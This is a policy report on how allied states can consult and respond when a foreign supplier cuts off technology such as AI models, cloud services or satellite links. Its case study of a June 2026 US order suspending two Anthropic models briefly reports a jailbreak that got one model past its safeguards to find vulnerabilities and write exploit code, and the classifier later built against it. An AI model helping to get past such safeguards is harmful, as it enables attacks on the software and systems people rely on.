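# How allied states can respond together when a technology supplier cuts one of them off

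## How can dependence on a technology supplier be used against a state?

Most states rely on technology they do not make. Ministries keep their files on cloud services run by American companies, banks and hospitals are building foreign AI models into their daily work, and the chips behind all of it come from a supply chain with very few companies. A dependent state is one that cannot quickly replace what a foreign supplier provides, and the supplier state is the one with legal power over that supplier. A cut-off happens when the dependent state loses a technology it was using because the supplier state ordered the company to stop providing it or the company itself decided to stop.

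Cut-offs are still rare, but they drew far more attention in 2025 and 2026, when the United States used or threatened them against an international court, a country at war and, in June 2026, every foreign user of two leading AI models. Allied states began to ask what they could do together when one of them is cut off. The answers depend on what the supplier can withhold, who gives the order and why.

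### The layers on which states depend

An AI service that users see as one product depends on several layers of inputs, and different states control different layers.

The bottom layer is materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and precision machinery. According to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*, China extended its export controls in April and October 2025 to the medium and heavy rare earths and to the technology and equipment for processing them. The next layer up is chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines for it.

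Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that supply over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. TSMC manufactures these and nearly all other leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and fits them with fast memory that comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. So although the Dutch, the Taiwanese and the South Koreans depend on American clouds and models, as almost everyone does, Americans also depend on each of them for part of the chip supply chain.

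Once installed in data centres, the chips provide compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Compute is highly concentrated, though the degree depends on the measure. By location, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI count. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. By electrical power, the United States had 67% of identified AI data-centre capacity in 2024, and *AI climate trajectories shaped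 by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects 73% in 2030. The older, often-quoted figure of 90% of compute for the United States and China together rests on a 2025 count of large chip clusters. The customs estimate gives about 82%, which still leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

In a cut-off, who owns a data centre matters more than where it is. An American order binds Microsoft wherever its machines are, including in Ireland.

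Few governments own much of this hardware. Most rent computing over the internet (the "cloud"), and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked AI models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most of the best models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's servers and the developer can refuse them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies, so anyone with enough computing power can keep running the model within the limits of its licence.

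A state may have its own copy of a system and still gradually lose the use of it if the supplier stops providing security patches, spare parts and engineers. The US government allowed for this when it restricted the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei, licensing some supplies so that existing networks could keep running. The last form of dependence is on satellite links. SpaceX, a private American company, runs Starlink, which provides internet access from orbit where cables and masts are missing or destroyed.

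Many governments now fund "sovereign AI", meaning national data centres and models, to reduce this dependence. CNAS tracks 184 such projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those the partner is American. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A state that builds a national data centre no longer depends on a foreign cloud provider, but it depends more on a foreign chip designer. This can be an improvement, because chips already installed keep working after an export ban and a rented service does not.

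### Cutting a state off and reaching its data

States can use other states' dependence on a network against them, a pattern the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named weaponised interdependence in 2019. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal power over a hub therefore has power over everyone who uses it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to AI and describes its two forms: the chokepoint effect, in which the controlling state shuts an adversary out of the network, and the panopticon effect, in which it monitors the traffic. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, has been used in both ways. The US Treasury obtained European payment data from it after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under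 EU law and American pressure.

Debates about "digital sovereignty" often confuse foreign access to data with the power to cut off a service. Chavez (2026) argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that this leads to bad policy, because the two problems need different remedies. If a customer encrypts its stored data and keeps the key, an American order to hand over the data yields scrambled files, but the encryption does not keep the service running. European ownership of a cloud provider may put data out of American reach, but the service can still stop if it runs on American chips, software or updates. Surveillance has its own law and courts, so this report focuses on cut-offs.

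### How a cut-off works in law

A government usually cuts off a customer by making it illegal for a company to keep serving that customer, and the company then ends the service. The American rules deserve the most attention because American companies dominate cloud services and AI models.

American sanctions target people and organisations, and most rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and the Treasury names a party, after which American firms cannot legally deal with that party without a Treasury licence. The order overrides any contract the customer has with an American supplier.

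Export controls apply to goods and technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence based on the destination, the use or the type of user, including the user's nationality. It can refuse the licence, or revoke one it has already granted, without notice. It can also write to a single company to require a licence for certain exports, without issuing a general rule. Woodward and Rogoyski trace how these controls moved from chips in 2022 to the weights of closed models in January 2025, under a rule that the next administration withdrew, and then to AI models already in service in June 2026, through a letter of this kind.

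A supplier state can also restrict goods made abroad. Under its "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims control over some foreign-made products if American technology, software or equipment went into making them. In 2020 it widened the rule for Huawei, a Chinese company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, stopped making Huawei's chips. In October 2025 China wrote a comparable rule that would have required a Chinese licence for foreign-made products with even traces of certain Chinese materials, but a month later it suspended the rule for a year. Under rules like these, a dependent state cannot get around a cutoff by buying the same thing from a third country if the factory there also needs the supplier state's permission.

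A proposed order can do damage even if it never takes effect. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. Chavez recounts that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

### Four situations that look alike

Whether and how allies may respond to a cut-off depends on which of four situations has occurred, though all four feel much the same to the state that is cut off.

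The plainest way is to cut the state off and attach a demand. On 28 February 2025 a meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelensky in Washington ended in a public quarrel. Within a week the United States had paused arms deliveries to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing, and had suspended Ukrainian users' access to commercial satellite images that the US government buys. American officials wanted Kyiv to commit to negotiating with Russia. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire, and Washington resumed the intelligence and the arms. It is hard to say how much the intelligence pause contributed, because the arms had stopped too. Economic coercion usually means using or threatening trade or investment measures to make a state change a decision that is its own to take. Intelligence passed between governments is neither trade nor investment, so the clearest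 recent case of a demand backed by a cut-off may fall outside the definition.

A threat to cut off technology can work even while the service continues. On 9 October 2026 the United States declared sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the tribunal in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes. If the court has not met American concerns within 180 days, American companies and banks may no longer deal with it. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson 2026) calls this an ultimatum. Until April 2027, licences allow ordinary business to continue, including email and web hosting. The court had already taken precautions. According to Cybernews, it had paid salaries months in advance when Washington first floated such sanctions in 2025, and had replaced Microsoft's office software with a German product. Because the court is an organisation and not a state, a charge of economic coercion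 would have to rest on what the sanctions do to the states that host, fund and belong to it.

Sometimes a supplier state cuts off access for security reasons without demanding anything. The June 2026 order on the two AI models is one example. Officials issued it over a feared cybersecurity flaw, and it named no target country. An ally that lost access suffered a real loss but had no decision to reverse and nothing to concede, so the usual test for coercion was hard to apply.

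A company can also choose to deny a state service without any government telling it to. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta 2026) recounts that SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, had decided not to activate the company's Starlink service in the area. The American government had not required this, so Ukraine had no responsible government to protest to.

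In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a government or a supplier is responsible for a cutoff. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, which falls somewhere between a government order and the company's own decision. The best-known case is even less clear. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Khan lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, maintained that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, heise online reported in *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft then told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect Khan. Chavez writes that Microsoft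 later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service altogether. If those reports are right, the sanction led Microsoft to pressure the court into disconnecting Khan. Allies who want to respond to a case like this will first have to establish who did what.

### Why armed forces are especially exposed

A cut-off does more harm when it comes in the middle of a military operation. A tax office can recover from a week without its cloud provider, but a drone that loses its link halfway to the target is lost. Gupta worries at least as much about a quiet cut-off, in which a provider slows its responses, lets accuracy slip or swaps in an older model while denying that anything has changed. A delay of 200 milliseconds in a targeting system could ruin a strike. Gupta gives no example of a provider doing this, so the argument is only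 about what dependence makes possible.

Armed forces also buy equipment they cannot modify themselves. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare suite, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the jets. Other supplies cannot be bought on any market. When the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, no company could have sold Ukraine a replacement.

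Armed forces can have good reason to rely on foreign suppliers despite this risk. *Counting on the Cloud* (Fiott and Calcara, 2025) describes how Ukraine moved sensitive government data to commercial clouds early in the war, while Russia was attacking its infrastructure. Microsoft supported the study, but its support hardly affects the point, since keeping the data on Ukrainian servers would have been riskier. States at war accept dependence because the alternative is worse, so they tend to be most exposed where they most need the technology.

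### Why a state is weaker alone

A supplier that cuts off a mid-sized country loses one customer, while the country may lose its government email, its AI services and part of its defence. This imbalance gives the supplier leverage, and the law makes it easy to use against a single state because sanctions name their targets and export rules can vary by country. The January 2025 American rule on chips and AI models treated even allies differently. It sorted the world into three tiers, giving eighteen close allies preferential access while capping the computing power that others, including some allies, could import. Washington withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

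Ranking states also gives each one a reason to bargain for itself. The United Arab Emirates obtained a promise of continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad". A state that has such a promise, or hopes for one, could put it at risk by supporting a neighbour.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that coercion also harms the supplier by driving customers away, and that repeated coercion drives them away faster. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University, quoted by Cybernews, interprets the American licence for the court's email and web hosting as an attempt to avoid giving Europe's sovereignty movement another argument. Such restraint has some value, but it depends on customers being able to leave, and leaving is slow.

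Moving off a cloud platform can mean rebuilding applications and retraining staff. An American-backed industry group estimates that the EU's proposed sovereignty rules would cost €115 billion over a decade, while the European Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion. Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* notes that the group opposes the rules, so its estimate deserves suspicion. The time needed is less disputed. The draft law aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Philenews' *Η ψηφιακή κυριαρχία της Ευρώπης*, and that target covers all 27 member countries together.

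Building a leading AI model is harder still. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. It concludes that no mid-sized economy could sustain such a programme alone without something like a war economy. The paper argues for a joint programme, and a state content with a model some months behind the best could spend far less by adapting an open-weight one. But a cut-off takes effect in days, which leaves little time to do this.

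Satellite navigation shows how long a full replacement can take. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The possibility of denial persuaded its European allies to build their own system, Galileo, which they began planning in the 1990s. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016.

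## What happened when allies lost access to two American AI models in June 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company decided not to sell it openly. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own code before attackers got similar tools. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). None of the partners was an EU organisation, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026).

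On 2 June Anthropic offered places to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. It did not publish the full list, but the Financial Times named NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*.

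Organisations on the list could not use the model until they met Anthropic's security requirements. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access. ENISA therefore lost an offer of access in the cut-off, rather than a tool it was already using. The same may be true of other organisations, though it is unclear whether NATO had active access.

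On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

### The order of 12 June

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use either model without a licence, including its own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

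The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them.

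Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. It gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, and they found the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could switch off. These results come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

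The government's worry also had some basis. A tool that finds flaws faster than nearly any human expert would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service, and officials had to decide quickly whether its safeguards had failed. Their choice of whom to cut off is harder to defend. As IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out, the order restricted access by nationality rather than by the threat each person posed. It cut off a French or British engineer defending a power grid but did nothing about an American cybercriminal.

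### A new reading of export law

Commerce's letter, known as an "is-informed letter", relied on two powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce had never used these powers this way, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter covered remote use, which gives the customer no copy of the model, whereas the withdrawn rule of January 2025 had covered a model's trained parameters, which can be copied and carried abroad. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress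 was still considering a bill that would give the department power to control remote use. The letter also turned a rule about the military intelligence services of a few hostile countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Allied governments that rent American software could assume, based on those opinions, that export controls did not cover it. If the new reading holds, Commerce could cut foreign customers off from many other cloud services by sending the provider a letter.

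### Why no ally could cover for another

The direct damage was modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and without any contractual remedy. That complaint is fair, but it mostly concerns what would happen if they lost a service they had used for years.

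The order singled out no ally and demanded nothing. Chavez describes it as a general withdrawal of the product from foreign markets. Germany or France might have run urgent work for Italy on their own accounts if Washington had cut off only Italy and the rules had allowed it. This most natural form of mutual help was not possible in June, because every ally lost the same two models at the same moment. Mutual support, like insurance, is most useful when members suffer losses at different times. Customers abroad also had no copy of the models to share, since they used them over the internet, through Anthropic or an American cloud company.

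Switching to another American supplier would have helped only up to a point, because the customer would still have depended on the United States. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from Anthropic's American rival OpenAI, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

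The order would have let Americans keep both models, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that verifies its customers' nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and its American customers would then have no reason to complain. Better identity checks would therefore probably make such an order more dangerous for allies.

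### How access came back

Americans got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that safeguards were now good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use it. Ten days earlier, leaders at a summit in France had used the same phrase for a scheme to give foreigners access. Lutnick's partners were all American companies and agencies, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes, although their foreign employees could use the model too. Governments outside the United States still did not know when they would get either model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

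Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and a large amount of computing power for government testing.

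All of these promises were made to Washington. No ally helped set the terms on which its own hospitals and banks regained the service. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be part of the process so that they can apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

After the legal restriction ended, foreign organisations in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated with the US government on when they could have it. According to Axios, Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again. The reversal therefore settled the matter for these two models but left allies as exposed as before to another letter cutting off access.

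### The "trusted partners" proposal

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States, happened to meet in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. Some allies had already reacted. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, treated the episode as a warning about relying on a few models. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said, but it would be wrong not to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

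At Evian, allied representatives raised a more specific idea with American officials, chiefly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Selected "trusted partners" would get access to advanced American models despite the restrictions and use them to strengthen their cyber defences. Diplomats described the plan to Reuters, whose report Arab News carried as *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. Among the open questions were who would choose the partners and whether Washington could drop one at will. If it could, the scheme would restore access without making it more secure.

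On the last day of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, publicly said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of such models but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). His main argument was that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment. He added that France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said that democracies needed unrestricted access to the best models to protect critical infrastructure, TechCrunch reported, citing the Financial Times.

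The leaders adopted nine statements, but none was about access to AI models. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine advanced AI. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that this task concerned AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, also lists commitments to share data and evaluations of AI models and to exchange more information through the G7's group of cyber experts. These measures are useful, but none would have given ENISA access to the models.

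Macron went further at the closing press conference and announced that the leaders had agreed to build a platform for cooperation among democracies, which ministers would finalise in September. According to the official translation, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the platform was meant to set common standards and share information about security risks. Even as Macron described it, the platform was not clearly a way to regain access to a model.

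The accounts of Evian describe conversations at a dinner and a working lunch. None mentions a government formally asking for consultations, though one may have done so. The allies were unusually lucky to have the American president and commerce secretary in the same town within days. Without the summit, they would have needed another way to call a meeting.

The allies probably did not change Washington's mind. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited progress in talks with Anthropic, the published terms dealt with safeguards and government testing, and American organisations got Mythos 5 first. Macron's commercial argument may have carried weight in private, but there is no sign that the allies threatened any consequences if Washington refused. In the last full week of June, with the controls still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure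 supply chains for AI and critical minerals. They had their own reasons to join, but they signed before the models came back a few days later, on terms they had not negotiated.

### What the EU and Britain had by September

The EU dealt with Anthropic directly. ENISA met the company on 18 June, as the two had arranged before the order. On 1 July the Commission said that it would intensify the talks and that the offer of Mythos had still not led to effective access. EU officials were also in the United States that week to plan a regular dialogue on technology, which was expected to cover advanced AI models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity.

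ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that the agency would get access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the order made harder. The order can explain only part of the delay, since Commerce lifted it after 18 days. The Commission credited its "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention a G7 scheme. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

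Anthropic also launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had been among the first organisations outside the United States to examine the original Mythos, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. According to ECO, the Financial Times quoted a British government source as saying that national security officials feared the lack of early access was a sign of what was to come. The June order was no longer in force, so Britain had no American measure to ask Washington to reverse.

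## What does a promise to consult commit a state to?

A consultation commitment is a promise to meet and discuss a response when a member asks, but not to adopt any particular response. It would give allies a meeting even when no summit is scheduled. States have made many such promises, at first about military threats and more recently about trade. The best-known ones don't mention AI models or cloud services, so whether they cover a cutoff of either depends largely on how broadly their wording can be read.

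### Five promises on paper

The oldest of these promises is Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO. Members must consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", a member's territory, political independence or security is under threat. The leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea made a looser promise at Camp David in August 2023. Their *Commitment to Consult*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a few sentences long.

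Three texts from 2023 deal with economic pressure. At Hiroshima in May, the G7 (2023) leaders launched a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion, through which members share warnings, assess cases together and explore joint responses. In November, the 14 members of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), an American-led grouping that includes Japan, India and Australia, signed a supply chain agreement, according to *Supply Chain Agreement*, a page by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. The agreement set up a Crisis Response Network with one senior official from each country. That month the EU also adopted *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it answer economic coercion with trade, investment and procurement measures. Article 7 of the regulation covers cooperation with other countries.

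| | Who can call a meeting | On what ground | How soon | Does it bind? | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, Article 4 | Any member | Its own opinion that a member is under threat | No deadline | Yes, as a treaty duty to consult | Nothing beyond the consultation |
| Camp David | No procedure; all three promise to consult | Regional "challenges, provocations, and threats" to shared interests | "In an expeditious manner" | No | Nothing; the three "intend" to share information and coordinate |
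| G7 platform | No procedure | Economic coercion of members or partners | "Regularly" | No | Nothing; members explore responses under their own laws |
| IPEF network | Any party | A supply disruption, present or imminent | Within 15 days of a request | It is a treaty, but the network "should" meet | Nothing; the network helps members cooperate |
| EU, Article 7 | The European Commission | Similar coercion of another country, or that country's interest in the case | No deadline | It binds the Commission, not the other country | Nothing; joint responses are optional |

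None of the five promises obliges a state to do more than talk, but they differ in whether they would lead to a meeting. After the order of June 2026, a NATO member could have called one under Article 4, because the treaty does not confine "security" to armed attack and each member judges for itself whether security is threatened. The G7 platform and Article 7 both exist for economic coercion. Because the order came with no demand, a reluctant government could have objected that it was not coercion and that neither applied.

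The IPEF agreement suits a cut-off better because the loss triggers it, whatever the motive. An affected country also decides for itself whether a disruption has occurred. But the definitions in the *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience* cover goods and the services "directly related to the production or movement of goods", so a bank's loss of an AI model would probably fall outside them. South Korea might have argued that Samsung and SK Hynix needed Mythos to protect their chip factories. Even if it had asked for a meeting on the evening of the order, the network could have waited until 27 June to hold one, three days before the controls ended.

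A legally binding promise to consult isn't necessarily stronger than a non-binding one. The Camp David leaders wrote that their commitment creates no legal rights or obligations, so no court can enforce it. The IPEF agreement is legally binding, but any party may take measures "it considers necessary" for its essential security. A party with a complaint about another can only ask for more consultations, which can start as late as 60 days after the other side replies. According to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The IPEF Supply Chain Agreement* (2023), any resolution is likely to be "more power-based than rule-based" because no tribunal can hear the case.

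### What members have done with them

NATO members invoked Article 4 nine times between the treaty's signing in 1949 and September 2025. Turkey invoked it five times, Poland twice and Estonia once, and eight eastern members invoked it together on the day Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Every request concerned a military or terrorist threat.

The results of NATO consultations have varied a lot. When Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO ambassadors met the same day, and the alliance announced extra defences for its eastern members two days later. In 2020, after air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Syria, Turkey received mostly a statement of solidarity. In 2003, before the Iraq war, Turkey asked for consultations because Belgium, France and Germany were holding up plans to defend it. The allies approved the plans six days later, in a committee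 on which France did not sit.

NATO members can meet quickly under Article 4 because each keeps an ambassador and staff at the alliance's headquarters in Brussels. The G7 has no headquarters or permanent staff, and a different member country chairs it each year.

That may partly explain why there is so little public record of the G7 platform's work. In October 2023 trade ministers meeting in Japan welcomed the platform's "ongoing work", according to the WTO Center's *G7 Trade Ministers' Meeting in Osaka-Sakai*. The following July the trade ministers promised to address "potential, emerging, and ongoing cases" of coercion, including through the platform, but they named no case (G7, 2024). The G7's 2025 summit in Canada ended without a joint leaders' statement.

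In 2026 ministers gave coercion a good deal of attention but stopped mentioning the platform. On 6 May the G7 (2026) trade ministers, meeting in Paris, expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions on critical minerals, and said they were ready "to take actions, where necessary". Jiji Press, in *G7 Ready to Take Actions against Economic Coercion*, interpreted this as a reply to China's controls on rare earths. The threat was not new, since the ministers had used the same words in July 2024. At Evian in June, the G7 (2026) leaders added that they would act "where necessary in a coordinated manner". In 2023 they had warned that attempts at coercion would "fail and face consequences". The 2026 texts still say that coercion will fail but no longer mention consequences.

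For minerals, the leaders' declaration did set up something new, a non-binding Critical Minerals Resilience and Production Alliance that is open to partners outside the G7. It aims to bring members' dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and magnets below 60% by 2030. The International Energy Agency and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, are to supply data for early warnings, and members will hold emergency exercises. Under the G7 (2026) terms for the alliance, a group of senior officials meets at least every three months, helped by a small support unit that has no decision-making power.

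Officials may still be using the G7's 2023 platform without saying so, since they would have good reason to discuss a partner's weaknesses in private. But the G7 has not publicly credited the platform with a joint response to any particular case. *Economic Security and Supply-Chain Resilience* (2026), a review of the G7's work by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, found that its outreach to other countries had "largely remained underdeveloped". That outreach matters because the 2023 text promised support to small economies that can't defend themselves.

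There is even less evidence that the other commitments have had an effect. There is no well-known case of a country calling an emergency meeting of the IPEF network over a cut-off, or of the Commission opening talks with another government under Article 7. American, Japanese and South Korean officials confer after North Korean missile tests, but they did that before Camp David too, so it is hard to tell what the commitment added.

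### Choices in writing a clause

A group that wanted a consultation clause for technology would have to settle several points that these texts leave open.

If members can meet only about coercion, they will spend the first days arguing about whether a cutoff is coercion. It makes more sense to let a member request a meeting because it has lost a service, and to discuss the supplier's motives at the meeting. With such a low threshold, members might call meetings over every outage. NATO's record suggests that governments are sparing with requests, although the comparison is imperfect because an Article 4 meeting makes headlines and a call between technology officials would not. A group could limit requests to services that governments, hospitals, power grids or armed forces need.

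The IPEF agreement's 15-day deadline is more than adequate for a shipping delay. But a cut-off like the June order can take effect the same evening, so a technology clause needs a deadline in hours. To meet it, each member needs someone on duty at weekends with the authority to answer.

Deciding who should attend a consultation is hard. Technical officials know which systems have stopped and what might replace them, but they can't commit money or send a protest to another government. Ministers can do both, but gathering them takes time and they need the facts first. Holding one meeting for officials and another for ministers a day or two later solves most of this.

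Companies hold much of the information and have reasons to withhold it. A bank that admits it can't work without one supplier reveals that weakness to its competitors and possibly to attackers. A company may also fear that the supplier state will punish it for talking. The Anti-Coercion Instrument requires the Commission to protect confidential information and, where necessary, the identity of whoever provided it. A consultation clause needs similar protections, or officials will have to guess at what companies won't tell them.

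Members can also harm the state that has lost its supply, by buying the capacity it can no longer use or by negotiating their own exemption while the group is still talking. Nobody had asked the European governments that joined Pax Silica in late June to wait until the two models were available again. A duty not to undercut the target would have required them at least to consider whether signing that week weakened the others' position. The duty has to be short-lived, because few governments would freeze their dealings with a large supplier state for months.

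The last question is whether the states must record the result in writing. Evian, for example, produced no agreed text on access to AI models. A written record makes it harder for governments to disagree later about what they promised. But it can also reveal their divisions, and a member that publicly offers help may become the next target. A group could circulate the full record among members and publish only a summary.

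Some promises require states to consult before they adopt a measure. Institut Montaigne proposes that G7 members discuss major new subsidy and procurement schemes in strategic sectors before introducing them. The same rule for export controls would let allies object while officials were still drafting. It would be difficult to keep, though, because officials who fear a security flaw won't want to wait or tell others about it.

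### A model clause and its first 72 hours

A clause that follows these choices could be as short as this:

> A member may request consultations if it has lost, or has received notice that it will lose, a foreign technology on which its government, essential services or armed forces depend. No other member may contest the request. Officials with authority to speak for each member shall meet within 12 hours, and ministers within 60 hours. Within 48 hours every other member shall report what it has lost and what help it can offer. Members shall use information from companies only for the consultations and protect its source. Until ministers have met, no member shall accept new terms of access from the supplier state or take up supply that the requesting member has lost. Within 72 hours the chair shall record in writing what each member will do, including members that will do nothing, and publish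 a summary.

Suppose Portugal belongs to a group of nine states with this clause, and the supplier state is not a member. At six on a Friday evening, a foreign AI company tells the Portuguese health ministry that its home government has ordered it to stop serving Portuguese public bodies by half past seven. Forty hospitals use the company's model to decide which scans a doctor should see first. The order mentions national security and makes no demand of Portugal.

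Portugal sends its request at nine o'clock, which starts the consultation period. The request only has to describe what has stopped, include the company's notice and list what the hospitals need. Portugal doesn't have to show that anyone is coercing it, which its lawyers couldn't do that night.

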